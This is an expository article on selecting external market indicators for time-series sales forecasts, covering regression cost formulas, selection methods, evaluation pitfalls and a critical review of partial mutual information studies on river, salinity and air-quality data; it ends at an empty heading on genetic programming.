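# Choosing external market indicators for time-series forecasts by algorithm or by expert judgement

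## What an external indicator adds to a forecast and what it costs

A time-series forecast extends a record of past values, such as a firm's monthly sales, into the months ahead. The simplest methods use only that record. Forecasters can also use exogenous indicators ("indicators" for short), which are outside series such as producer prices, car registrations, interest rates or consumer confidence. These move with the series the firm wants to forecast, called the target series, or, better, move before it. Public databases hold tens of thousands of indicators, and a firm can leave the choice among them to an algorithm, to people who know the market, or to a mix of the two.

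A tyre maker forecasting its monthly sales for the coming year might use car registrations, because more cars on the road mean more worn tyres later. Producer prices for rubber might also help, if dealers stock up before a price rise. Either indicator could matter at a delay of one, four or eleven months, and the firm may have only five years of sales data to work this out. In *Time series forecasting with exogenous variables*, a review centred on financial markets, Lima, Fernandes and Lima (2024) list choosing the variables and their delays among the main difficulties of the field. They warn that a poor choice can lead to overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in past data and then forecasts badly.

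### The model

A standard way to combine the firm's own history with outside series is a linear regression. For a forecast made at the end of month $t$ for the month $h$ steps ahead:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{11}\beta_s D_{s,t+h} + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\phi_r\, y_{t+h-r} + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\gamma_p\, x_{p,\,t+h-\ell_p}$$

*Tactical sales forecasting using a very large set of macroeconomic indicators* (Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of this form. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the level. Each seasonal dummy $D_s$ equals 1 in one calendar month and 0 in the others. Only eleven dummies are needed because the constant already gives the level for the twelfth month.

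The terms in $y$ are the target's lags, meaning its values one month earlier, two months earlier and so on, and they capture momentum. When one of those months is still in the future, the model uses its own forecast for that month.

The last sum contains the indicators. The lag $\ell_p$ is the number of months by which the forecaster shifts indicator $p$ back before entering it in the model, and $\gamma_p$ is the indicator's weight. Car registrations at lag 2 and at lag 3 count as two inputs, so the candidate pool (all indicators at all their lags) grows quickly. Sagaert and colleagues start from 67,851 monthly series and allow lags of 1 to 12 months, which gives 814,212 candidate inputs.

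### What the forecaster knows on the day

An ex ante forecast uses only values that the forecaster has on the day of the forecast, while an ex post forecast also uses later values of the indicators. Anyone testing a model on historical data can make an ex post forecast by accident, because the data already include those later values.

An ex ante forecast can use only indicator values from months that are already over. An indicator at lag $\ell$ enters with its value from month $t+h-\ell$, so $\ell$ must be at least $h$. A forecast one month ahead can use any lag from 1 upwards, but a forecast twelve months ahead needs a lag of at least 12, because lag 11 would require next month's figure. (If the statistical office publishes a month late, the minimum is 13.) With lags capped at 12, the pool of Sagaert and colleagues shrinks from 814,212 inputs at one month ahead to 542,808 at five months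 and 67,851 at twelve, and the forecaster has to fit a new model for each horizon. The remaining inputs also tend to be weaker, since many series might lead tyre sales by a quarter but fewer are likely to lead them by a full year.

An indicator's unknown future values can be forecast too, which adds that forecast's own error. Sagaert and colleagues avoid doing so because much of an indicator's value lies in the turning points it records, which a forecast of the indicator is most likely to miss. They accept some loss of accuracy instead, and in their case knowing the future values would have cut error by 8.6%.

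Some inputs don't have this problem. *Forecasting with regression*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, points out that calendar variables such as seasonal dummies and public holidays are known years ahead, so the two kinds of forecast are the same for them. A firm's own plans are known ahead almost as reliably. *Causal models and predictors*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives an example in which a product's monthly sales have a correlation of 0.87 with advertising in the same month and 0.00 with advertising a month earlier. The firm can use the same-month figure because it sets its own advertising budget. If the predictor were car registrations, with the same two correlations, it would be close to useless even one month ahead unless somebody could forecast registrations. The same chapter warns against testing a weather-driven sales model on the weather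 that occurred, because the firm will have only a weather forecast when it uses the model.

### The cost of one input

An indicator with a real relationship to the target can still make the forecast worse, because the firm has to estimate that relationship from a short record, which introduces error.

Suppose the part of the target that seasonality and its own lags don't explain follows $y = bx + \varepsilon$. The firm has standardised the indicator $x$ to mean 0 and variance 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1, and there are $n$ months of data. The noise contributes 1 to the expected squared forecast error whatever the firm does, so the decision about the indicator affects only the error above 1.

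If the firm leaves $x$ out, it forecasts zero and misses $bx$. Since $x^2$ averages 1, this adds $b^2$ to the expected squared error.

If the firm puts $x$ in, it needs a value for $b$. Least squares gives

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = b + \frac{\sum x_i \varepsilon_i}{\sum x_i^2}.$$

The second term is the estimation error. Its variance is $1/\sum x_i^2$, and the sum is close to $n$, so including the indicator adds about $1/n$. For a Gaussian (bell-curve) indicator the exact figure is $1/(n-2)$.

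With $n = 60$ that comes to 1/58, or 0.017. Leaving out an indicator with $b = 0.1$ adds 0.010 to the error, while including it adds 0.017, so the firm forecasts better by ignoring a real relationship. Including this indicator would improve the forecast only after 102 months, or eight and a half years, of data. The break-even correlation at 60 months is about 0.13, which corresponds to 1.7% of the variance left in the target.

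For $p$ Gaussian indicators fitted together the added error is

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short proof of this classical result, which requires $n$ to exceed $p+1$. The table below applies the result to 60 months. Its last column compares the root of the expected squared error with that of a forecaster who knows every coefficient exactly.

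| Inputs | Added squared error | Increase in root squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.093 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.204 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.513 | 23% |
| 30 | 1.034 | 43% |
| 50 | 5.556 | 156% |

The first few inputs add little estimation error to a forecast, but the error grows rapidly as more are added. A monthly model already has eleven dummies and some lags of its own series as inputs before any indicator is added. In *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, Breiman and Freedman (1983) worked out the number of inputs that minimises squared prediction error and found it to be a small fraction of the number of data points.

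The more inputs a model has, the more signal each additional one must contribute to improve the forecast. In Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison of a full set of $p$ inputs with a smaller one, dropping a single input improves the forecast whenever the signal lost is below $1/(n-p-1)$. The lost signal includes only what the remaining inputs cannot replace. With 60 months of data ($n=60$), the twentieth input must contribute 0.026 and the fortieth 0.053, about three times as much as the first.

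These figures are only a guide for real economic series, because they assume that each month is an independent draw, which is seldom true of monthly data. The Gaussian assumption, if anything, understates the added error. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that for any distribution of the inputs no method can guarantee an added error below $p/(n-p+1)$, which for ten inputs and 60 months is 0.196, against the Gaussian 0.204. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the added error was higher than the formula gives when samples were small and extreme values were common. Mourtada's bound applies to a forecaster who assumes nothing about the coefficients. Doing better with a large pool of indicators requires some assumption about their coefficients, usually that most are zero or near it.

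In practice nobody knows $b$. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, consider adding a second indicator to a model that already contains one. They find the same break-even, with the second indicator worth keeping if $nb^2(1-\rho^2)/\sigma^2$ exceeds about 1, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\rho$ the correlation between the two indicators. They then ask how strict a significance test should be when $b$ has to be estimated from the data. They arrive at a 16% level, far looser than the customary 5%. The Akaike information criterion, a common score that balances a model's fit against its number of coefficients, implies the same level. The choice has a modest effect for any one indicator. With 50 observations, compared with always keeping the indicator, testing at 5% lowers squared error by 1.8% if the indicator is worthless and raises it by about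 3% if it is moderately strong.

That advice suits a handful of plausible candidates, and Castle and colleagues note that the trade-off depends on how many candidates are likely to matter. About 10,900 of 67,851 unrelated series would pass a 16% test. Searching also makes the best-fitting series look more useful than they are. Among 10,000 series of pure noise, the one that best fits a 60-month target will typically have a correlation of nearly 0.5 with it, while a real indicator needs only 0.13 to be worth including. The cost formula doesn't account for this effect because it assumes the inputs were chosen before anyone looked at the data.

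A useless indicator can also harm later forecasts. If a change in vehicle tax makes registrations jump, any weight on registrations will also move the sales forecast. Castle and colleagues attach this caveat to their loose significance level. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, says that the coefficients of such indicators drift towards zero as the forecaster re-estimates the model with new data, which reduces the harm somewhat.

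### Ways of choosing

A filter scores candidates by a statistic, such as their correlation with the target, without running the forecasting model, so it is fast enough for almost any pool of candidates. If it scores them one at a time, five near-copies of the same price index will all rank high. More careful filters therefore score what a candidate adds to those already selected.

A wrapper trains the forecasting model on a set of inputs, records the error, and tries another set, so it can find inputs that help only in combination. This takes a lot of computing time. Thirty candidates form more than a billion possible sets, so wrappers test only some of them, often using an evolutionary algorithm that recombines the better sets found so far.

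An embedded method makes the selection while fitting the model. The best-known example is LASSO, which picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_p |\beta_p|.$$

The penalty on the right sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. When two inputs are nearly identical, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other. This works well for forecasting, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of the two drives sales.

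In expert selection, people who know the market pick series by hand, or they name themes ("tyre wear", "freight") and a keyword search collects the matching series. Expert selection takes staff time and scales badly, but experts can know things that 60 months of data cannot show, such as how long a truck tyre lasts. Any of these methods can also be used for pre-screening, which means cutting the pool before another method makes the final choice.

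### Measuring the error

Squared error keeps the algebra clean, but studies of business forecasts often report one of two other measures. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in the units of the target. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual value before averaging:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum |y - \hat y|, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{m}\sum \left|\frac{y-\hat y}{y}\right|.$$

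If a firm sells 100 tyres in one month and 400 in the next, and its forecast misses by 20 tyres both times, the MAE is 20 tyres and the MAPE is 12.5%. Managers like the MAPE because they can compare it across products. However, it is undefined when actual sales are zero and can become very large when they are close to zero. It also favours low forecasts, because a forecast can fall short of actual sales by at most 100% but can exceed them by any percentage.

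A single test period is weak evidence because one outlier or shift in level can make the worse model look better (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). The usual remedy is rolling-origin evaluation. The forecaster fits the model on data up to some month (the origin), forecasts the next $h$ months, then moves the origin forward one month and repeats both steps. In Svetunkov's example, a series of 25 observations with origins from 15 to 22 gives eight forecasts at each of one, two and three steps ahead. The training data can grow with each step, or the forecaster can drop the oldest month each time to keep their length constant. Because the forecast periods overlap, one unusual month can cause errors at twelve different origins when the horizon is twelve months, so a hundred errors carry much less information than a hundred independent ones would.

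Choosing inputs requires dividing the data further, into three periods. The forecaster estimates the coefficients on the training period, then compares models on the validation period to decide which inputs to keep and how large to make $\lambda$. The test period is used only to measure the chosen model's error. Cross-validation can replace a separate validation period by holding back different slices of the earlier data in turn. Sagaert and colleagues set $\lambda$ this way, with ten slices, and then measure error on later months.

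Indicators have to be chosen without using the test period, because the lowest of many errors is partly luck. If 100 sets of inputs are equally good, the one with the lowest error over twelve months will look better than it is. If the published result comes from those same twelve months, it will make the forecast look too accurate. At least one study in this field has this problem, because it chose its inputs on its test period. Experts can introduce the same bias, since someone who has lived through the test months may name the indicator that happened to matter in them.

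### Three questions that studies often merge

"The selection worked" can mean three different things.

Researchers can check whether a selection method found the true inputs only where they already know them, which in practice means data they generated themselves. Nobody knows the true inputs for real sales data. Significance tests on the selected inputs do not reveal them, because, as MathWorks' *Time Series Regression VII* warns, using the same data to build a model and then to draw conclusions about its parts is misleading. The model's predictive accuracy can still be tested fairly, and a forecaster may not need the true inputs anyway. *Causal models and predictors* cites a correlation of 0.62 between countries' stork populations and their birth rates, which would be some help in guessing a birth rate if nothing better were available.

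A reported gain from selecting indicators can mean that error fell compared with using every input. An R tutorial, Modern Forecasting's *«smooth» package for R. Common ground. Part IV. Exogenous variables. Advanced stuff*, starts with 21 shifted versions of one leading indicator of sales and uses a stepwise procedure that keeps eight. The scaled error (MAE divided by the typical change from one period to the next) falls from 0.166 to 0.159 over the last ten observations. This gain is small and comes from a single forecast origin. It is also ex post, since the forecasts use indicator values from the test period. The full set can also be a very weak benchmark, because with 50 inputs and 60 months of data, removing almost any input will reduce the error.

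Or it can mean that error fell compared with a univariate benchmark, a model that uses only the target's own past. Common benchmarks are exponential smoothing, which weights recent months more heavily than old ones, and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. The firm needs this comparison to decide whether to use indicators at all, because a correlation doesn't show that an indicator improves the forecast. Ice cream sales and temperature rise together every summer, for example, but a model with seasonal dummies already accounts for that pattern.

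Indicators that truly affect the target can still make a forecast worse. Suppose 30 independent indicators all affect the target, each with $b = 0.1$, and the target's own past holds no further information. The firm again has 60 months of data. Its expected squared error is 1.30 with no indicators and 2.03 with all 30. A method that chooses ten of them without looking at the sales data gives 1.44. All ten affect the target, and using them is much better than using all 30, but the firm would forecast better still from its own sales history alone.

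## Partial mutual information on artificial series and river flows

Filters usually use correlation, which measures only how close two series come to a straight-line relationship and does not account for what the inputs already chosen can predict. Partial mutual information (PMI) addresses both limits. Hydrologists developed it to choose inputs for rainfall and river forecasts, and nearly all the published tests use environmental data, so a firm forecasting sales has to judge how far the results apply to sales data.

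### Mutual information

The mutual information of two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If $f(x,y)$ is their joint probability density and $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are their separate densities,

$$I(X;Y) = \iint f(x,y)\,\ln\frac{f(x,y)}{f(x)\,f(y)}\,dx\,dy.$$

If the variables are independent, their joint density equals the product of their marginal densities, so the logarithm is zero everywhere and $I$ is zero. Any dependence makes $I$ positive. With natural logarithms, $I$ is measured in nats.

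For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ the integral reduces to

$$I = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

With Gaussian data, mutual information ranks candidates in the same order as the size of their correlation, so it adds nothing beyond correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives mutual information of 0.144 nats. A correlation of 0.13, the break-even for adding one indicator with 60 months of data, gives 0.009 nats.

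Mutual information helps when the relationship is nonlinear. Suppose $x$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and $y = x^2$. The correlation is zero, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, yet $x$ determines $y$ completely. The mutual information is $\tfrac23\ln\tfrac32 + \tfrac13\ln 3 = 0.637$ nats, which equals the total uncertainty about $y$. Electricity demand is somewhat similar, since it rises on both very cold and very hot days.

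### Removing what the chosen inputs already predict

Plain mutual information still gives nearly identical indicators similar ranks. For example, a forecaster might have three Gaussian indicators of tyre sales. A rubber price index has a correlation of 0.6 with sales, giving 0.223 nats of mutual information. A second rubber index has a correlation of 0.95 with the first and is related to sales only through the first, so its correlation with sales is 0.57, giving 0.196 nats. Car registrations, which are unrelated to rubber prices, have a correlation of 0.3 with sales, giving 0.047 nats. A forecaster who picks the top two gets both rubber indices, although the second adds no information about sales beyond the first.

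Sharma (2000), in *Seasonal to interannual rainfall probabilistic forecasts for improved water supply management*, proposed PMI as a remedy. In a companion paper of the same title, Cordery, Lall and colleagues (2000) used it to choose predictors of quarterly rainfall at Warragamba dam. The forecaster first removes from both the candidate $x$ and the target $y$ whatever the already selected inputs $Z$ can predict:

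$$x' = x - E[x\mid Z], \qquad y' = y - E[y\mid Z].$$

PMI is the mutual information of these two residuals, which the forecaster estimates from $n$ observations as

$$\text{PMI} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{f(x'_i,y'_i)}{f(x'_i)\,f(y'_i)}.$$

In the tyre example, adding the first rubber index to the model lowers the second index's score from 0.196 to zero. The score for registrations rises from 0.047 to 0.076, because rubber prices no longer obscure the link between registrations and sales. In the Gaussian case, PMI depends only on the partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two residuals. A partial correlation of 0.5 therefore again gives a PMI of 0.144 nats.

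The full procedure is a loop:

1. Put every candidate, at every lag, in the pool and start with no selected inputs.
2. Predict the target and each remaining candidate from the selected inputs, and keep the residuals. In the first round these are just deviations from the mean.
3. Estimate the densities of the residuals and compute each candidate's PMI.
4. Take the candidate with the highest PMI and test whether chance could explain its score.
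5. If it passes, add it to the selected inputs and return to step 2. If it fails, stop.

The densities in step 3 usually come from kernel estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and averages the curves. Their width matters a great deal. Curves that are too narrow turn chance clusters into apparent structure, and curves that are too wide blur real structure away. The usual default, for data with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, is

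$$h = \sigma\left(\frac{4}{d+2}\right)^{1/(d+4)} n^{-1/(d+4)},$$

which suits Gaussian data. Step 2 also uses kernels. Its "general regression neural network" is, despite the name, a weighted average: it predicts sales in one month by averaging sales over all months, with the most weight on months when the selected inputs had similar values.

The loop considers one candidate at a time, so it can miss two inputs that matter only together. Step 2 removes only the predicted average, so if a selected input affects how widely sales vary around that average, some of that effect stays in the residuals.

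### When to stop

Kernel estimates of mutual information are above zero even for independent series, so the loop needs a threshold. Sharma used a bootstrap, shuffling the data 100 times to break any link, recomputing the score each time, and accepting the candidate if its real score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. Fernando, Maier and colleagues, in *Efficient Selection of Inputs for Artificial Neural Network Models* (2005), objected that a reliable threshold needs 5,000 to 10,000 shuffles, which would make the method impractically slow.

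The test has two other weaknesses that more shuffles would not fix. First, it is applied to the best of many candidates, which makes a false positive more likely. With 15 independent, useless candidates, the chance that at least one exceeds a 95% threshold is 54%. Second, shuffling removes the persistence of a series from one period to the next, so the threshold is too low for slow-moving data, which includes most economic series.

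Fernando and colleagues proposed looking for outliers among the scores instead. If only useless candidates remain, their scores should be much alike, so a score far above the rest marks a real input. The Hampel distance measures how far:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{highest PMI} - \text{median PMI}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the scores from their median. The loop continues while the distance exceeds 3. The rule needs some useless candidates in the pool to compare against, which is rarely a problem with many lags.

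The bootstrap and Hampel rules were each tested on about 1,000 points from each of two artificial series, with 15 candidate lags. In the simpler series, each value is noise plus the value three steps earlier multiplied by −0.9 if that earlier value was negative or 0.4 if it was positive. Lag 3 scored 0.066 nats, above the bootstrap threshold of 0.034, and had a Hampel distance of 12.6. Both rules selected it and then correctly stopped. In the other series, the true lags were 6 and 10. The Hampel rule selected only those two, but the bootstrap rule, even with 1,000 shuffles, also selected lag 14, which scored 0.0330 against a threshold of 0.0324.

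May, Maier and colleagues, in *Non-linear variable selection for artificial neural networks using partial mutual information* (2008), developed the version that later studies mostly use. They compared the bootstrap with the Hampel distance and two other rules. One stops adding inputs when another input no longer improves the Akaike information criterion. The other uses a threshold from a table that May, Dandy and colleagues, in *Critical Values Of A Kernel Density-based Mutual Information Estimator* (2006), had computed by simulation, assuming Gaussian data. According to May's *Developing Artificial Neural Networks for Water Quality Modelling and Prediction* (2009), avoiding the bootstrap cut computation by about 90% and made the selection more accurate.

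### The linear rival

Partial linear correlation uses the same loop, but linear regression replaces the kernel average in step 2, and the ordinary correlation between the residuals replaces mutual information in step 3, so it needs no density estimates or kernel width. The version that May and colleagues introduced stops when another input fails to improve the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra inputs more heavily than Akaike's.

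May concluded that linear measures are a flawed basis for choosing neural network inputs, because these measures found all the correct inputs only when the data were linear. Later results are more mixed.

### Finding known inputs

In *An evaluation framework for input variable selection algorithms for environmental data-driven models* (2014), Galelli, Humphrey and colleagues built 26 data sets with known true inputs. Most are fully artificial, and the others combine real inputs, such as river measurements, with a model's output. The sets have 70 to 4,739 observations and 3 to 160 candidate inputs, and they differ in noise, nonlinearity and overlap between candidates. Each algorithm ran on 30 versions of every set, for a total of 780 runs.

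Besides PMI and partial linear correlation, the comparison included a tree-based method and a wrapper. The tree-based method ranks candidates by how much they help an ensemble of 500 regression trees. The wrapper uses a genetic algorithm to search for the set of inputs that gives a small neural network the lowest penalised error.

They scored each selection by

$$SA = 0.7\,\frac{k}{K} + 0.3\left(1-\frac{p}{P-K}\right),$$

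where $K$ of the $P$ candidates are true inputs and the algorithm selects $k$ true and $p$ false ones. An algorithm that picks two of three true inputs and one of twelve false ones scores 0.74. The weights make missing a true input costlier than adding a false one.

Five of the data sets show how much the results depend on the data:

| Data | Observations, candidates | PMI | Partial linear correlation | Tree-based method | Wrapper |
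|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear series, true lags 1, 4 and 9 | 500, 15 | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |
| Same series, short record | 70, 15 | 65% of true inputs, none false | Perfect | 65% of true inputs, 20% of false | 65% of true inputs, none false |
| Curved function, moderate noise | 250, 50 | Perfect | Slightly lower | Perfect | Slightly lower |
| River flow in Kentucky, skewed output | 4,739, 21 | 50% of true inputs | Perfect | Little affected by the skew | All true inputs, 20% of false |
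| Two inputs that matter only jointly, one decoy | 200, 3 | One true input and the decoy | Only the decoy | All three | All three |

Galelli and colleagues do not name a best method overall. They advise against PMI when the output is far from Gaussian, because PMI's default kernel width assumes a Gaussian distribution. They suggest a wrapper when inputs matter only in combination, and a simple linear measure such as partial correlation when there are fewer than about five observations per candidate.

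That last piece of advice matters most for monthly business data, but little evidence supports it. Only two of the 26 sets have fewer than five observations per candidate. One is the short linear series in the table, where a linear method has an obvious advantage. The other is a curved series with 70 observations, where both methods did about as well as they had with 500, so PMI stayed ahead. However, partial linear correlation also found the right lags of both threshold series, which bend sharply at zero. Correlation can detect a bent relationship as long as it has some overall slope.

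The linear method was much faster than PMI or the wrapper. On the short linear series, it took 0.4 seconds, while PMI took 2.2 seconds and the wrapper more than six minutes. With 160 candidates and 4,115 observations, the linear method took about two and a half minutes, PMI about two and a half hours and the wrapper about 80 hours.

The accuracy score would be a poor guide with a large pool of candidates. Suppose 3 of 1,000 candidates are true inputs and an algorithm selects all three along with 50 false ones. Its score is 0.985, which is almost perfect. But a linear regression with those 53 inputs and 60 months of data would have an added squared error of 53/6 (nearly nine) times the noise variance.

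A referee asked Galelli and colleagues to include real data and a measure of predictive accuracy, which is what practitioners mostly care about. They declined, arguing that accuracy also depends on the model and how well someone fits it. The next experiment shows that this is a real problem.

### Forecasting two rivers

Tran, Muttil and Perera, in *Investigation of artificial neural network models for streamflow forecasting* (2011), checked both the selected inputs and the resulting forecasts. They used four series:

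- the linear series with true lags 1, 4 and 9
- an artificial series that depends on another series at lags 1, 4 and 6, partly through squared terms
- the daily flow of a US river from 2006 to 2008
- the monthly flow of the Eildon river in Australia from 1891 to 2007.

For each series, they used PMI to select from 15 past values, or lags, and forecast one step ahead. They kept the last 20% of each series for testing and divided the rest at random into training data (60% of the total) and validation data (20%). They trained a feed-forward neural network, in which signals travel only from input to output, and a recurrent one, which feeds some signals back as a form of memory. They ran each network once with all 15 lags and once with the lags selected by PMI.

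Partial mutual information (PMI) selected exactly the true lags of both artificial series. For the US river it kept only the previous day's flow, and for the Eildon it kept lags 1, 3 and 13.

Their main measure of forecast quality was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the squared errors with those of always forecasting the mean:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}.$$

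A perfect forecast has an efficiency of 1, and one no better than the mean has 0. The results on the test data were:

| Series | Network | E, all 15 lags | E, selected lags | Hidden neurons, all lags / selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear artificial | Feed-forward | 0.680 | 0.662 | 10 / 6 |
| Linear artificial | Recurrent | 0.670 | 0.701 | 4 / 8 |
| Artificial with squares | Feed-forward | 0.934 | 0.935 | 6 / 4 |
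| Artificial with squares | Recurrent | 0.924 | 0.932 | 4 / 12 |
| US river | Feed-forward | 0.455 | 0.620 | 4 / 6 |
| US river | Recurrent | 0.363 | 0.525 | 6 / 8 |
| Eildon river | Feed-forward | 0.613 | 0.695 | 2 / 8 |
| Eildon river | Recurrent | 0.570 | 0.560 | 8 / 8 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that PMI did not improve the forecasts. That fits the artificial series, where the differences are small, but it is hard to reconcile with the river results, where efficiency rose in three of four cases, twice by about 0.16. Taken alone, the river figures would be evidence in favour of PMI.

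The experiment is too small to show whether selection makes a difference. If it made none and each comparison were a coin toss, at least three of the four would still favour selection 31% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because two networks share each river.

The compared networks also differ in size. Tran and colleagues chose the number of hidden neurons by trial and error for each case, and that number changed along with the inputs in every row except the recurrent network for the Eildon, where efficiency fell slightly.

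The largest gain probably reflects poor training of the 15-lag network more than the benefit of selecting lags. On the US river's training data, the feed-forward network had an efficiency of 0.397 with all 15 lags and 0.506 with one. A well-trained network with 15 lags should fit its training data at least as well as a network with one of them, because it can give the other 14 zero weight. In a linear regression on some 880 days, 15 inputs would add less than 2% of the noise variance to the squared error, far too little to explain the gap. The linear regression that Tran and colleagues ran for comparison, with all 15 lags, had a test efficiency of 0.470 on this river, higher than both networks with the same inputs.

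Some of the printed figures must also be wrong or on different scales. For a single test series, the mean squared error divided by $1-E$ must equal the variance of the series, but the four pairs of figures for the US river give values from 0.118 to 0.166.

For each of the two rivers, all the candidates were past flows of the same river. Even a clean result would therefore have been about which of a target's own lags to keep, a narrower question than choosing external market indicators.

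### Other water and air forecasts

Fernando and colleagues used outside series to forecast the salinity of the River Murray at Murray Bridge, South Australia, 14 days ahead. The inputs were salinity, flow and water level at several places. Including lags, they had 1,323 candidates and about 2,000 daily observations. The Hampel rule selected 11 inputs, while the bootstrap would have selected more than 20.

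They compared their network with earlier ones for the same site. On the validation data, the root mean squared error was 50 units of electrical conductivity with their 11 inputs and 59 with the 51 inputs of an earlier study. But the period they used to select the 11 inputs included those validation days. The comparison on 1992 to 1998 is fairer because they did not use those years to select the inputs. The errors there were 87 with 11 inputs and 86 with 51. Two other networks, with 13 inputs from an earlier form of PMI and 21 from a different method, had errors of 95 and 113, though their developers had divided the training data differently.

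PMI matched the larger model with about a fifth of the inputs but did not beat it. May, Dandy and colleagues, in *Application of partial mutual information variable selection to ANN forecasting* (2008), found something similar for water quality in pipe networks, where their smaller models predicted about as well as an existing approach that takes every input within a time window. Fewer inputs make a model easier to maintain and explain, but these results don't show that they reduce error. With thousands of daily observations, surplus inputs do little harm to accuracy, so there was less to gain from removing them than there would be with 60 monthly observations.

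PMI can also reject every outside indicator. *A feature selection method for air quality forecasting* (Mesin, Orione and colleagues, 2010) used it to choose among more than 120 candidate inputs for forecasting the next day's fine dust in Gothenburg, including temperature, wind, rain and other pollutants. Using three years of data, PMI selected only the previous day's maximum, mean and minimum dust levels. In the following year, the forecasts had a root mean squared error of 6.24 micrograms per cubic metre and a correlation of 0.91 with the actual values. Mesin and colleagues suggest that the dust record already reflects the weather. They report no other forecast for comparison, so we can't tell whether adding the weather would have helped, or whether repeating the previous day's value would have done as well.

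### Newer estimators

Most later work replaces the kernel densities, the part that fails most easily. Li, Maier and Zecchin (2015) studied how to adapt them to data that are not normally distributed, which is common in environmental data. *Direct coupling information measure from non-uniform embedding*, a 2013 paper on detecting links between time series, uses distances between neighbouring data points instead of kernel densities and adds lagged variables one at a time, chosen by their conditional mutual information.

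Quilty, Adamowski and colleagues (2018), in *Information-theoretic-based input variable selection for hydrology and water resources*, used an Edgeworth approximation, which describes a density by how it departs from a bell curve and has no kernel width to tune. They added a bootstrap that ranks candidates across resampled versions of the data, which reduces the influence of any single odd stretch. They compared both with PMI, partial linear correlation and two other estimators on artificial data, a rainfall-runoff example and real urban water demand. Non-linear methods generally did better, and the bootstrap version did best overall. Their conference abstract contains no error figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

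*Optimal model-free prediction from multivariate time series* (2015) changes the search rather than the estimator. The method first uses a causal algorithm to discard candidates that are linked to the target only through other candidates. It then estimates the joint mutual information of every subset of the remaining candidates, which can detect inputs that matter only together. The drawback is that it must estimate densities in more dimensions, and May's simulations showed that the error of such estimates grows with each added dimension.

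Recent forecasting models mostly use plain mutual information, if they use it at all. The model in *A Time-Series Foundation Model by Universal Delay Embedding* (2025) supports its forecast of one series with forecasts of the five others that share the most mutual information with it, measured on training data only. On a standard weather data set, this lowered the target's mean squared error from 0.101 to 0.098, about 3%. The ranking does not prevent the five from being near-copies of one another. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) uses mutual information only as a diagnostic, plotting it against the gain from another technique. In *ECTO* (2026), a wind-power model, part of the network replaces the separate filter by setting the weights of unhelpful groups of weather variables to exactly zero during forecasting.

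### Prices, sales and 60 months of data

Few published studies test PMI on economic series. Apart from a 2015 comparison with genetic programming, the two closest studies don't measure how much PMI improves out-of-sample forecasts when the candidates are market indicators. Pourdaryaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) chose inputs for electricity price forecasts with plain mutual information and a neural network. *Does Restraining End Effect Matter in EMD-Based Modeling Framework for Time Series* (2014) applies PMI to monthly business series from the NN3 forecasting competition, but only to choose among each series' own last 12 values, and it has no comparison model that skips the selection. The urban water demand in Quilty and colleagues' study is probably the series most similar to sales.

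A short history is likely to cause trouble. With 60 months of data, the default kernel width for a pair of variables is half a standard deviation, so the estimate smears each month over a large part of the data's range. With 2,000 observations, the width is 0.28 standard deviations. The width is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the sample size, so a few more years of monthly data barely reduce it.

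The noise is easy to calculate for a cruder estimate that divides each series into five equal groups, giving a grid of 25 cells with an average of 2.4 months in each. By the usual chi-squared approximation, two independent series then have an estimated mutual information of about 0.13 nats, nearly as much as the true value for two series with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 10,000 useless series would reach about 0.4, while a real indicator with a correlation of 0.5 would typically score a little under 0.3. Under ordinary correlation, the best useless series and the real indicator would score about the same. Kernel estimates give different figures but have the same problem, because a method that can detect any shape of relationship can also find more false relationships in noise.

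The stopping rules don't scale to such pools either. Even if the scores of useless candidates followed a bell curve, about 90 of the 67,851 series in Sagaert and colleagues' tyre study would lie more than 3 Hampel units above the median by chance. Galelli and colleagues found that most algorithms performed worse with fewer than five observations per candidate. At that ratio, a firm with 60 months of data could consider only 12 candidates, or one indicator at twelve lags.

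The computation needed to score every candidate once grows with the number of candidates times the square of the number of observations. For the tyre study's 814,212 candidate inputs and 60 months, that product is 2.9 billion, close to the 2.7 billion for Galelli and colleagues' largest salinity data set, on which PMI took two and a half hours. A firm could therefore run PMI on the whole pool, but most of the top-ranked series would have scored well by chance. It would be safer to run PMI on a dozen candidates that someone had already picked by other means, although most of the selection would then have happened before PMI was run.

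## Genetic programming on artificial series and economic data

Genetic programming evolves formulas that predict the target and selects the indicators that appear in the best one, which makes it an embedded method. Unlike a filter such as partial mutual information, it searches for the inputs and the form of their relationship with the target at the same time. Economists have tried it on output, prices and volatility, so this evidence is closer to business forecasting than the river studies are.

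### Evolving a formula

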